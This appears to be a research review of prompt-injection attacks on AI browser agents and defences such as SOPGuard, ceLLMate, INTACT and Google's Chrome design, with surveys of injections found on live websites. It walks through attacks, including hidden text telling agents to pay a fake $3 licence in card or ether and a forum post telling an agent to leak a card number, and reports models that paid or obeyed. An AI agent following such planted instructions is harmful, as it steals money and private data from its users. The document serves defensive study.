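| Claude in Chrome, August 2026 | Professional red-teamers | Number of attempts not published | Off and on |
| BrowseSafe++, October 2026 | Mostly taken from live websites, then rewritten by programs | Adapted automatically; up to 64 attempts per task | Off |

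These results can't be used to rank Atlas, Claude and Comet. The most useful comparisons are between versions of the same product on the same test, and Anthropic's are good evidence that its agent became much harder to fool between 2025 and 2026. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's tests without its collection of attacks, which it has good reason to keep from criminals. Developers are also more likely to publish results that have improved, so the failures they admit, such as the resignation letter in OpenAI's test, need less checking than the successes they report.

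The rates also cover only attacks on the model's judgement. They don't measure limits that ordinary code enforces, such as Google's restrictions on the origins Gemini in Chrome can work with, or flaws in the software around the model. TechRadar's *No clicks, no permission prompts. Just visit a page* describes one such flaw in Claude's Chrome extension. Koi Security found that a malicious page could take control of the extension without a click from the user, through a cross-site scripting flaw on part of Anthropic's website. Anthropic fixed the problem with an update.

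## Tests of limits enforced outside the model

Retraining a model against known attacks makes it harder to mislead, but a browser can also limit what a misled agent can do, as Perplexity did by blocking access to local files. Blocking a whole category of access removes a function. Researchers and Google have proposed finer limits that let the agent keep reading, typing and buying but check its steps. These designs differ mainly in how much the checks depend on a model.

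### SOPGuard

Wang and colleagues published SOPBench and a defence called SOPGuard in June 2026. SOPGuard, which they added to BrowserOS, extends the same-origin policy to the agent by recording which site each piece of the agent's information came from.

Suppose a user asks the agent about an order on a shop's site, and the agent reads her card number there. She then asks it to answer a question on a gardening forum. An attacker has posted in the thread, instructing the agent to include the card number in its answer. SOPGuard's five parts deal with this as follows.

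1. **Label database.** SOPGuard keeps a record alongside the agent's history. Each entry contains an identifier, a piece of text, the origins the text came from, and the identifiers of any earlier entries it was derived from.
2. **Labelling.** When the agent reads the shop page, SOPGuard stores the text as entry 1 and labels it with the shop's origin, (https, shop.example, 443).
3. **Propagation.** The agent writes a note that includes the card number. SOPGuard asks the model which entries the note draws on. The model names entry 1, so the note becomes entry 2 and inherits the shop's label. A note based on two sites would get both labels.
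4. **Detection.** The agent tries to type the number into the forum's reply box. SOPGuard looks up the text and compares its labels with the forum's origin, (https, forum.example, 443). If even one label differs, it stops the typing.
5. **User confirmation.** A pop-up names the two origins and offers "Approve" and "Deny". The number reaches the forum only if the user approves.

Ordinary code does the labelling and the comparison, but propagation depends on the model. Code alone could label every new text with every site the agent had visited, but then almost any reply on the forum would set off a warning. Wang and colleagues compared the model's labels with the correct ones, dividing the number of labels in both sets by the number in either. GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955 with two to ten sites. GPT-5.4-mini scored lower, so a browser that used a small model to save money would get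 less protection.

A wrong label matters most if the model attributes the card number to the forum itself, because SOPGuard then detects no difference and gives no warning. Wang and colleagues tried to cause this mistake with specially written posts in 100 test cases. Posts written by hand had almost no effect, while automatically refined ones raised the violation rate slightly but needed many more attempts.

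#### Results, and the effect of approving everything

SOPGuard reduced violations on SOPBench to 0.00. It increased running time by 2.07 to 5.79 per cent; the largest increase was from about 55 to 58 seconds per task. On three general benchmarks, the agent's scores with and without SOPGuard differed by little more than one percentage point, and no difference was statistically significant. The agent completed only 16 to 53 per cent of those tasks even without SOPGuard, so the results are weak evidence of SOPGuard's effect on harder tasks. The agent completed all 100 harmless tasks across different sites both with and without SOPGuard.

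Wang and colleagues count a transfer the user approves as the user's own decision and not as a violation, so the zero violations recorded with SOPGuard don't include attacks that succeed because the user approved a warning. On SOPBench's imitation of X, about 54 per cent of attacks on BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 succeeded without SOPGuard. With it, the same share would succeed if users approved every warning, and about 27 per cent would if they approved half at random. The tests didn't include users making these decisions, so the real figure could be anywhere from zero to about 54 per cent.

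SOPGuard still has an advantage over detectors that look for planted instructions, because it doesn't need to recognise an attack. Wang and colleagues tested five such detectors on their pages, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. Perplexity's original BrowseSafe detector missed between 41 and 64 per cent of the attacked pages, depending on which site the pages imitated.

### ceLLMate

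SOPGuard tracks data moving between sites, so it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the user's project on the site where the agent is working. *ceLLMate*, which researchers at the University of California San Diego released in December 2025, limits the agent's actions instead.

It does so by checking HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website's server. A request to place an order has much the same form however the agent reached the checkout. Rules about clicks would be hard to write, because a click at the same point on the screen can open an email or delete it. Rules about which addresses the agent may open are easy to get around. In a preliminary experiment, an agent that couldn't go directly to the site Hacker News searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

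1. A website publishes an "agent sitemap", a list that matches requests to actions such as viewing a cart or placing an order.
2. The site, or another trusted party such as a company's IT department, writes policies for those actions. One policy might allow orders up to a chosen amount.
3. The user asks for a coffee maker from Amazon for less than $50. A model selects the policies that the task needs and fills in the amount.
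4. The user confirms the selection, which then stays fixed.
5. ceLLMate checks every request from the agent's session and blocks those that the policies don't allow.

A model makes a judgement only at step 3, where it sees the user's request and the policy descriptions but no web pages, so an attacker's page can't influence that judgement. The model can still make mistakes. In a test with 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks, each of three models chose the right policies for at least 94 per cent of the tasks in each category. Filling in values was harder, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got both the policies and the values right in only 26 of 32 shopping tasks. In one error, a model treated a wishlist as a shopping cart.

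The researchers tested ceLLMate's blocking by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely. They wrote 12 scripts that carried out WASP's attacks on GitLab directly, such as deleting projects and stealing access keys, while the policies allowed only reading and writing issues. ceLLMate blocked all 12. This is good evidence that the code enforces its rules, but every attack needed an action that the policies didn't allow. The researchers left out WASP's Reddit attacks because these are mostly harmful comments, and a policy that allows comments doesn't check what they contain. The card number in the gardening forum would get through for the same reason.

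On GitLab, ceLLMate made a series of page visits take 7.25 to 15 per cent longer, depending on the length of the sitemap. The work it requires of websites is a bigger obstacle. The researchers wrote sitemap entries for 51 GitLab functions by hand, and a site's developers would have to update the sitemap whenever the site changed. The agent is no safer than before where the sitemap has gaps. ceLLMate also gives the agent no access for a vague request such as "purchase a coffee maker", which doesn't name a shop.

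### INTACT and the web-semantics proposal

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, October 2026) proposes INTACT, a system that works without help from websites. It uses distinctions that browsers already make, such as that a button can submit a form but a paragraph can't, whatever text it contains. An agent that receives the whole page as one text or image loses this distinction, so words in the paragraph can lead it to press the button.

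INTACT records what each element of a page can do and who created or changed it, such as the shop itself or an advertiser's script. It then shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a list of the steps chosen so far, which contains no text from other elements. If the model chooses to click or type, ordinary code applies that choice only to the element shown. An instruction in a paragraph to click a distant button can therefore cause, at most, a click on the paragraph itself, which INTACT rejects. INTACT prompts the user before any step on a third party's element.

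In the main test, Iqbal planted attacks in copies of 1,091 real web pages and told the model to obey them, so that it would act like an agent that an attacker had fully persuaded. A conventional planner, which saw the whole page, followed 73.1 per cent of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8 per cent reached a request for the user's consent, and none went further. Most of these involved the attacker's "Continue" button, which looked like the next step in a form. In 546 of the attacks, the attacker used a field to request data from elsewhere on the page, and INTACT never copied the data.

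Consent requests would also be fairly rare. With INTACT, users would have seen none in 979 of the 1,091 harmless tasks, and about half of the remaining 112 tasks involved cookie notices. Users may be more likely to read requests if they seldom see them.

The headline figure for lost function understates INTACT's drawbacks. In 3.7 per cent of tasks, a model acting as judge found only the conventional plan suitable. The judge also rated 10 per cent of INTACT's plans unsuitable, compared with 4.9 per cent of the conventional ones. The same model had written the plans, and nobody carried them out. INTACT also can't compare values in different parts of a page, so it would struggle to find the cheapest of several kettles. Planning typically took 83 seconds instead of 2.5. Iqbal estimates that running steps in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version.

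The test covered only single pages. INTACT trusts whatever a site itself delivers, so a stranger's comment on Reddit would presumably count as Reddit's own content. The comment's text couldn't steer how the agent uses other elements, but the agent might click a link in the comment without asking.

### Google's design for Gemini in Chrome

Google published its design on 8 December 2025, when Chrome's agent was still in preview. The company's account comes from Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. It combines fixed rules with several models:

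| Safeguard | What it does | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| User Alignment Critic | Compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it | A separate Gemini model |
| Origin sets | Limit which sites the agent can read and which it can also act on | A model judges which sites are relevant; the browser enforces the result |
| Address check | Restricts addresses that the model writes to known, public ones | A fixed rule |
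| Sensitive sites | Asks the user before the agent opens sites such as banks or medical services | A fixed list |
| Signing in | Asks before using a password stored in Google Password Manager, which the model can't read directly | Not specified |
| Purchases and messages | The agent tries to pause for approval or leaves the last step to the user | Largely a model's judgement |
| Injection detector | Checks each page and can block actions based on it | A model |

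The critic receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly. It would probably detect a newsletter sign-up that turned into messages to all the user's contacts, as happened in Zenity's attack on Atlas. It would be less likely to detect an action that resembles the task, such as buying the right watch from the wrong seller.

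The address check blocks a common way of stealing data. Several attacks on Comet sent data out by opening an address that contained the data, and such an address would not be on a list of known addresses. In August 2026, Zenity's researchers had difficulty sending Gemini to a malicious address, which is consistent with this, although they took control of a computer through Gemini another way.

In the full design of the origin sets, Chrome hides an iframe from the model if the iframe's site is unrelated to the task. Parker wrote that the first version tracked only the sites on which the agent could both read and act. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini could read another site's iframe. Iqbal also points out that hiding iframes doesn't remove text that an advertiser's script writes directly into a shop's page, because the browser treats that text as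 the shop's own. On 1,270 home pages, the browser's usual method missed 58.7 per cent of the elements that third parties had created or changed.

*ceLLMate* notes that permission for a whole site is also broad, since an agent allowed to send an email can delete one too. Parker gives no attack success rates, so it is unclear how much protection each layer adds.

### Confirmation prompts and approval fatigue

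All four designs leave some decisions to the user. A permission prompt helps only if the user reads it, understands it and is willing to say no. Vardanyan warned in November 2025 that frequent requests create "permission overload" and that users start approving them out of habit. He based this on his experience running his own agent, not on an experiment.

The evidence is better for agents that work with files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with such agents and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the agent had been acting without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had given the user too little information. These are reports of failures, so they can't show how often people approve something harmful.

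No published experiment appears to have measured whether each approval prompt makes users of browser agents more likely to approve the next one. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates this effect. The best policy changed with the assumed strength of the effect, so the simulation supports only the conclusion that fewer prompts help if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. When only large payments needed approval, a simulated attacker who split a payment into small ones succeeded every time, until the researchers added a limit on the total. Similarly, ceLLMate has an optional counter because a limit of $50 per order would otherwise allow two orders of $49.

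The wording of approval prompts is another weakness. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask whether to allow an action without giving any context, and the most informative displays appear with the rarest kinds of approval. One alternative is to have the user approve a whole plan at the start. This reduces interruptions, but the user must judge steps before seeing the pages involved.

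A detailed permission prompt can also be false. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) notes that many proposals build the prompt from text that the page or the model controls. A misled agent might then ask for permission to save a form when the button makes a payment. The proposed card takes its description from the action the browser is about to perform. It checks the action again immediately before it happens, in case the page has changed.

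### Separate browsing profiles

A user can avoid many of these decisions by giving the agent access to fewer accounts. Each browser profile has its own cookies, saved passwords and history. If she runs the agent in a profile where she is logged in only to the railway's site, a misled agent can't open her email or bank account there. Atlas's logged-out mode worked similarly, but kept the agent out of all her accounts.

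Vardanyan recommends going further, with specialised agents that can open only the sites on a fixed list. For example, an agent that copies customer records into the sales program Salesforce would have access only to Salesforce and the system that holds the records. The agent couldn't send data to a site off the list, but Vardanyan bases the recommendation on experience and general security principles, not on a comparison of attack rates.

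A separate profile for the agent helps only while the user keeps it separate. If she logs in to her email there so that the agent can find a booking, she also gives the agent access to password reset messages. A separate profile also may not protect files on the computer, or the local programs that Zenity reached through several agents.

### Lost functions and remaining attacks

The designs cover different attacks, so a browser could usefully combine them, at the price of more delays and refusals.

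| Defence | Public by the end of 2025? | Main cost to the user | Attacks it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | No, June 2026 | Interruptions when she wants to move data between sites | Harmful actions within one site; transfers she approves |
| ceLLMate | Yes | Refusal of vague requests; depends on websites for protection | Misuse of permitted actions, such as posting private data in a comment |
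| INTACT | No, October 2026 | Slow planning; no comparison between elements | Attacks that span several pages; dishonest sites |
| Google's design | Yes, though not all of it was in use | Pauses on sensitive sites and at payment | Actions that seem to fit the task; third-party text inside a trusted page |
| Separate profile | Yes, an ordinary browser feature | No help with accounts left out of the profile | Anything the agent can reach inside the profile |

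A fake sidebar that imitates the browser's AI panel gets past all the checks on the agent, because the user follows the fake panel's advice herself. A separate browser profile with no extensions helps a little, because a malicious extension in her everyday profile normally can't change pages in another profile.

Extensions that command the real agent, as in BragJack, are harder for Google's critic to stop because it may mistake the forged instruction for the user's goal and approve the actions that serve it. SOPGuard might still stop a transfer between sites, since its comparison doesn't depend on who gave the instruction. ceLLMate's developers assume that no malicious extension is present, and INTACT doesn't yet track content that extensions add to a page.

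## What has been seen in real attacks

By late 2026, criminals had put instructions for AI agents on live websites and had used fake assistant extensions to copy people's AI conversations. The researchers who found these websites saw many attempts, most of them crude, but usually couldn't tell whether any had worked. They reported no confirmed theft of money, cryptocurrency or accounts through Comet, Atlas or a similar browser agent.

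### How researchers searched the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues published the most detailed count in April 2026, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

1. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on a request to ignore earlier instructions.
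2. They searched the archive for these phrases and found 27,860 matches.
3. They added 3,346 matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find servers even if no website links to them.
4. Two reviewers removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed prompt injection.

This left 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl part, about one page in 124,000 contained an instruction, so an agent that opened 100 random pages a day would come across one roughly every three years. Real browsing isn't random, though, and the rate varied by site. It was lower on the most popular sites, but higher on job listings and shopping sites, even fairly popular ones.

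Google searched the same archive for *AI threats in the wild*, which it published on 23 April 2026. Each monthly collection contains two to three billion pages. Google searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to assess whether the text fitted the rest of the page, and had people check the results. It published categories and examples but no counts.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026, relies on Palo Alto Networks' own monitoring data. It describes 12 cases in detail and gives percentages for the whole collection, but not the number of pages they are based on. The collection evidently differs from the academic study's. Of the instructions Unit 42 found, 37.8 per cent were in plain view, whereas 87 per cent of those Khodayari and colleagues found were hidden from human readers.

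These searches can miss many of the attacks that matter most for AI browsers. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and sites that require a login, and it has no access to private emails or calendar invitations, which carried several of Zenity's attacks. A website can also show its instructions only to AI agents and give the archive a clean page. A search for stock phrases might well have missed the instructions that misled Comet and Atlas in most SOPBench runs, because they looked like a normal part of the page. Khodayari and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound for reasons like these.

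### Pranks, protests and promotion

Most of the instructions had little to do with theft. In the academic study, 8,894 were meant to disrupt the AI system or spoil its output, typically with requests for random numbers or nonsense. The study also found 4,093 meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, 3,096 meant to expose bots, for example by getting any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word, and 1,521 that promoted something, such as a product, a website or a job applicant. Some instructions had more than one aim, so these numbers add up to more than the total.

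Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but the people behind it were not necessarily criminals. A website owner who is tired of AI companies copying her articles might well add an instruction asking their programs for random numbers. Website operators themselves placed about 81 per cent of the instructions found in Common Crawl. Only 220, or 1.8 per cent, came from users, for example in comments. Brave's attack also reached Comet through a comment.

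Many of the instructions would probably never reach a browser agent. More than half were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before the page. Programs that collect web pages may read these headers, but an agent that works from a screenshot or the accessibility tree normally wouldn't receive them.

The dates also suggest that AI browsers were not the usual target. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages and found that about 66 per cent of those available from a year earlier, in late 2024, already contained an injection. Neither Comet nor Atlas existed at that time.

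Google found a similar mixture. Some authors changed AI assistants' tone as a joke, some asked for extra context in summaries, and some promoted a business. One site was designed to lure AI readers to a page that never finished loading. In Unit 42's collection, the largest category was irrelevant output, at 28.6 per cent. One page contained an instruction to write the word "cabbage" five million times.

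### Attempts at payment, data theft and destruction

| | Khodayari and colleagues | Unit 42 | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages searched | 1.2 billion addresses, plus results from Censys and Shodan | Not published | Two to three billion per monthly collection |
| Instructions found | 15,387 | 12 cases described in detail; total not published | Not published |
| Attempts to obtain payment | No separate category | 4 of the 12 cases | None described |
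| Attempts to steal data | 13 | 1 of the 12 | A small number |
| Destructive or disruptive computer commands | 157 | 2 of the 12 | Several websites |
| Confirmed success against an AI browser | None reported | None reported | None reported |

In Unit 42's four payment cases, attackers tried to make an agent take out a paid subscription, donate money, buy running shoes and send $5,000 through PayPal. A browser agent could in principle carry out these actions if the user was logged in to a payment service, so these cases are more relevant to AI browsers than most of the instructions in the academic study.

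The cases of destruction are less convincing. Unit 42 rates attacks by their intended effect because it has limited information about which ones work. A hidden instruction to delete an AI's database therefore counts as "critical", although most people's browser agents have no database to delete. The danger would be greater for a company whose agent has access to its servers.

Another page, which Unit 42 reported in December 2025, was clearly part of a scam. It advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount, with invented customer comments, and contained 24 prompt injection attempts aimed at an AI system that checks advertisements. If the system had approved the page, people could have seen the scam in an ordinary browser. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding.

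Attempts to steal data were rare in the academic study. Of the 13 attempts, nine targeted the AI system's own instructions and only four targeted secrets. Google also found few attempts, and its published example looked like a website author's experiment. It did not find significant numbers of attacks using the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. Criminals could have copied those methods, so either they had little interest or they used them where Google wasn't looking, such as in email.

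Google found 32 per cent more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. This may be an early sign of growing interest, but the increase is hard to interpret without the underlying numbers. A rise from 25 pages to 33 would give the same percentage as one from 25,000 to 33,000. Some of the change could also come from differences in which pages Common Crawl collected.

The security company Forcepoint published findings in the same week as Google. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the ten live examples included attempts at financial fraud, data destruction and the theft of API keys, which work like passwords for programs. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes one example with complete steps for a PayPal payment and another that led to a donation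 page on the payment service Stripe. Unit 42 had described a PayPal case and a Stripe donation a month earlier, so the companies may have found some of the same pages, and their totals can't simply be added together.

Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. But Forcepoint found the same wording on several websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

### A payment scam written for agents

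A more organised scam came to light in the summer of 2026. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as the documentation for a piece of software.

1. A developer asks an agent to solve a programming problem, and the agent searches for a particular software library.
2. The fake site appears high in the search results because its owner has filled the page with suitable keywords.
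3. Hidden text tells the agent that an error has occurred and that a $3 developer licence will fix it.
4. The agent pays by card or sends about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet.
5. After a cryptocurrency payment, the site displays a fake licence key, so the agent appears to have solved the problem.

The attacker also repeated the request in the part of the page that describes its contents for search engines. Zscaler suggests that some agents give more weight to this information than to ordinary text.

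Human visitors to the site would see a demand for the same fee, so the scam didn't depend entirely on agents. Zscaler linked the site to a GitHub account with ten code repositories, each connected to a similar site. One of those sites was the running-shoe site that Unit 42 had described in March. It looked like an isolated case in Unit 42's article but was evidently part of a larger operation.

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suspected that the attacker chose sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. Such small sums can be profitable only if many agents pay, but they give each victim little reason to investigate.

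Zscaler also found a copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency. Hidden text instructed AI systems to recommend the copy as the official site. A user who trusted the recommendation could then visit the fake site herself, without the agent taking any action. The result would resemble SquareX's Binance scenario, but without a malicious extension.

### Whether models follow the instructions

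Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions they had found on 13 models. Each model had to summarise the pages in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6 per cent.

The models followed 3.9 per cent of the instructions when the researchers reduced a page to plain text, but only 1.1 per cent when the models received an outline of the displayed page. Plain text does not show which sentences were hidden on the original page, so a model may mistake a hidden sentence for ordinary content. Small models were the most vulnerable, following 8 per cent of the instructions in plain text. The commercial models followed only five instructions in 800 runs.

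These rates are far below the rates Wang and colleagues measured for Comet and Atlas, but the tests are hardly comparable. SOPBench used instructions that researchers wrote to succeed, while many of those on the live web were jokes or protests. Khodayari and colleagues also gave the models no accounts and no way to act. Their result is good evidence that the average instruction on the web in 2025 was a weak attack, but much weaker evidence about how well the best attacks work.

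Zscaler tested the fake documentation site on an agent it had built with a web browser and a payment tool. It ran the test with 26 models and no real money. Four models paid the fee: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two of Meta's Llama models. The agent had no spending limit, and Zscaler had told it to operate independently. A browser that asked for approval before each purchase might have stopped all four payments, if the user noticed that the fee made no sense.

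No model accepted the fake DeBank site when Zscaler also supplied the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

The attacker's pages and the weakness in the models were real, but the payments took place in a closed test. Zscaler's conclusion that its tests demonstrated "measurable real-world impact" is therefore too strong. Zscaler did not test Comet or Atlas.

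### Fake assistants in the Chrome Web Store

In the clearest case of criminals obtaining data, they used malicious Chrome extensions rather than misleading a model. On 29 December 2025, OX Security reported two such extensions with more than 900,000 downloads between them. According to OX Security's *900K Users Compromised*, they imitated a legitimate AITOPIA product that adds a sidebar to any website for chatting with popular AI models.

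The extensions requested permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". They then copied users' conversations with ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, along with the address of every open Chrome tab. Every 30 minutes, they sent this data to a server the attackers controlled.

The larger of the two extensions had more than 600,000 users and the smaller more than 300,000, according to Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025). The larger one also carried Google's "Featured" badge, which many users would take as a sign that it was safe. The number of victims may be lower than these figures, since some people may have installed an extension twice or never used it, but the attackers probably still obtained conversations from a very large number of people.

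SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* reported that both extensions are no longer in the Chrome Web Store. This prevents new installations from the store but doesn't recover the stolen conversations. These may contain a draft contract or a description of someone's illness, which the user can't change afterwards as they could a password.

The security company Secure Annex calls this kind of theft "Prompt Poaching". Hackread's *Malicious Chrome Extensions Found Collecting ChatGPT and DeepSeek Data from 900,000 Users* applies the name to a wider trend.

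The case supports part of SquareX's argument about AI sidebar spoofing, because hundreds of thousands of people installed an AI sidebar from an untrustworthy developer. But these extensions recorded conversations rather than giving false advice, as SquareX's copied panel did. If the attackers only wanted to read what users typed, they did not need to deceive them about their banks or software.

The case is also weak evidence about the dangers particular to AI browsers, because the extensions worked in ordinary Chrome. Comet users could have installed them too, but it isn't known how many did. A fake installer for Comet or Atlas would exploit the same demand for AI tools and could do more damage, because a program on the computer isn't confined to the browser. Now that Atlas has closed, a website that still offers it for download is especially suspicious.

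### Why the lack of confirmed losses is weak evidence

Zscaler's report names no victim of the two campaigns it found. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents. Its entry on the campaigns, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), says that they resulted in "financial losses", but the OECD labels this summary as AI-generated. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the sum the site requested, and Zscaler thought they might have come from earlier attacks. They could also have come from people rather than AI agents, since the site tried to deceive both.

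These reports describe attempted attacks and successful tests, but none documents a victim of a misled browser agent. Thefts might have happened without appearing in the reports, for several reasons.

Fewer people used browser agents than ordinary browsers, partly because access to both Comet and Atlas was limited at first. An attacker can try a conventional phishing page on anyone with a browser. Criminals may not have found agents worth attacking yet, more because there were few targets than because the defences were strong.

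A theft through an agent is also hard to recognise. The agent's visit looks like the customer's own to a bank or shop. If the victim notices a $3 charge, she may assume she forgot about it. If she reports it, her bank may well record it as an ordinary disputed card payment, because neither she nor the bank knows that the agent was following instructions on a web page.

To prove what happened, she would need a record of the page as the agent saw it, because the page may have changed since. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited the affected pages in January 2026, three months after the archive had collected them, about 34 per cent of the instructions embedded in the HTML were gone, although some sites may have sent the researchers' browser a different version of the page. Browser developers may have better records of what their agents read and did, but outsiders have to rely on what the developers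 choose to publish.

The lack of confirmed cases suggests that large thefts through AI browsers were not common. Security companies spent much of 2025 and 2026 looking for real attacks, and the first to document a victim could have expected wide publicity. If agents had been emptying many bank accounts, customers would have complained and someone would probably have traced the cause. But a few large thefts, or many small ones, could easily have gone unnoticed.

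Past attacks are also a poor guide to future ones. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and criminals can use AI to reduce their costs. Any increase in losses will be easier to measure if shops and banks can distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, but Amazon accused Perplexity of configuring Comet to prevent this.

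## What analysts and public bodies advise

Companies had to decide whether to allow AI browsers before anyone knew how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Some of the analysts, government agencies and security specialists advising them tested attacks on the browsers, while others based their advice on the products' design or on general rules of computer security.

### Gartner's case for blocking AI browsers

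In December 2025, the research and advisory company Gartner told organisations to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future. Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts wrote Gartner's report for chief information security officers, according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. Gartner defines an AI browser as any browser with a sidebar that works on the user's current page and an agent that can act on websites, according to Thurrott's *Gartner*.

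Gartner's first concern is that, even without an attacker, the browser's sidebar can send page content, open tabs and browsing history to the developer's servers. Gartner considers the resulting loss of company data "irreversible and untraceable", according to Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025). An employee could cause such a loss just by asking for a summary of a contract.

Gartner called harmful actions caused by indirect prompt injection the main new threat. It also worried that agents would make ordinary mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight, and that employees would tell the browser to complete their security training for them. Preventing prompt injection would therefore address only some of these risks. The analysts expected mistakes to remain a concern, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* quotes their warning that cautious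 organisations might need to block AI browsers for longer.

Xu explained Gartner's advice in Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, written before March 2026. He gives no test results and doesn't estimate how often these problems occur. His one specific example is a critical flaw in Atlas, found days after launch, that might have given attackers access to users' accounts. Xu doesn't identify the flaw, but he may mean LayerX's attack on ChatGPT's memory, which wasn't limited to Atlas. Gartner's advice is best understood as a judgement that the products were immature. The 2026 demonstrations and SOPBench results support Gartner's concern about prompt injection better than Xu's example does.

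### Gartner's conditions for exceptions

Gartner did allow for trials. Xu advises a company to review the security of the AI service behind a browser first, and to block the browser if the service isn't acceptable. If it is, the company can run a pilot under these conditions:

- The participants understand AI well and use the browser only for low-risk tasks, without sensitive data or critical applications.
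- They keep highly sensitive pages out of their open tabs while using the assistant.
- They watch the agent and stop it if it behaves unexpectedly.
- The company turns off data retention, and participants regularly delete stored histories and memories.
- The company decides explicitly whether the assistant may connect to email and other business systems.

ITdaily's *Gartner* adds that companies should draw up a list of prohibited uses and actively monitor how employees use the browser.

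Xu suggests that companies experiment with products they already trust. For those that already keep sensitive data in Microsoft 365, he gives the example of Edge, if Microsoft adds more agent functions. This makes sense as a response to Gartner's concern about data leakage, since Microsoft already holds the data, but it does little about prompt injection. By August 2026 Edge had an agent, and SC Media reported that Zenity had used a calendar invitation to send it to a malicious site that ran malware in the background.

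### Replies to Gartner

An opinion piece in Security Boulevard argues that Gartner blamed the browser for a problem with AI agents in general. Employees can paste a confidential document into a chatbot from any browser, and banning Comet does not remove the assistants in Microsoft 365, Slack and Zoom.

The argument is convincing for data leakage but weaker for agents. An assistant in Slack can normally reach only Slack and whatever the company has connected to it, while a browser agent can use every site where the employee is logged in. The article also recommends several commercial products for monitoring AI but gives no evidence that they stop the attacks.

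Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security training company, told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last and that companies should assess each AI service instead. But two people who spoke to TechNewsWorld doubted that a company could do this. Will Tran of Spin.AI said vendors won't let customers audit a model's inner workings. Akhil Verghese of the AI consultancy Krazimo pointed out that the terms of service can change after the assessment. If they are right, Gartner's main condition for an exception is hard to meet, and the choice is closer to a plain yes or no than Gartner intended.

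A ban is also hard to enforce. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security expects employees to try AI browsers at home and bring the habit to work through personal devices and browser syncing. He warns that a website can recognise an AI browser with a few lines of code, so an attacker could show malicious text only to those browsers. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security recommends limits that don't depend on employees' judgement, such as restricting which sites the browser can reach and scanning its downloads.

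Most of these critics work for companies selling security products or AI services, and a complete ban would leave them less to sell. Gartner's advice is still the safer default for a company that doesn't particularly need a browser agent, because it loses little by blocking one. The critics have a stronger case where employees already use such tools and would probably keep using them unsupervised after a ban.

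### Guidance from national agencies

No national cyber security agency appears to have published guidance specifically on AI browsers by late 2026. The nearest equivalent is joint guidance for organisations on AI agents in general, which agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released on 30 April 2026 (NSA, 2026).

The agencies advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. Organisations should ideally use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), also advises organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value.

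The interagency guidance fits browser agents reasonably well. Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices*, a law firm's summary, includes filling in forms among the actions of the agents covered. It also says that the guidance concentrates on systems of several agents working together, so one agent in one person's browser isn't the main case. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre later summarised the guidance in a shorter document. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, that document warns that problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review.

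The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), released for consultation on 17 June, is for organisations that run agents. On 6 November, the agency and two other government bodies issued an advisory (listed among the agency's *Advisories*) on the safe use of personal AI agents, a category that seems to include browser agents.

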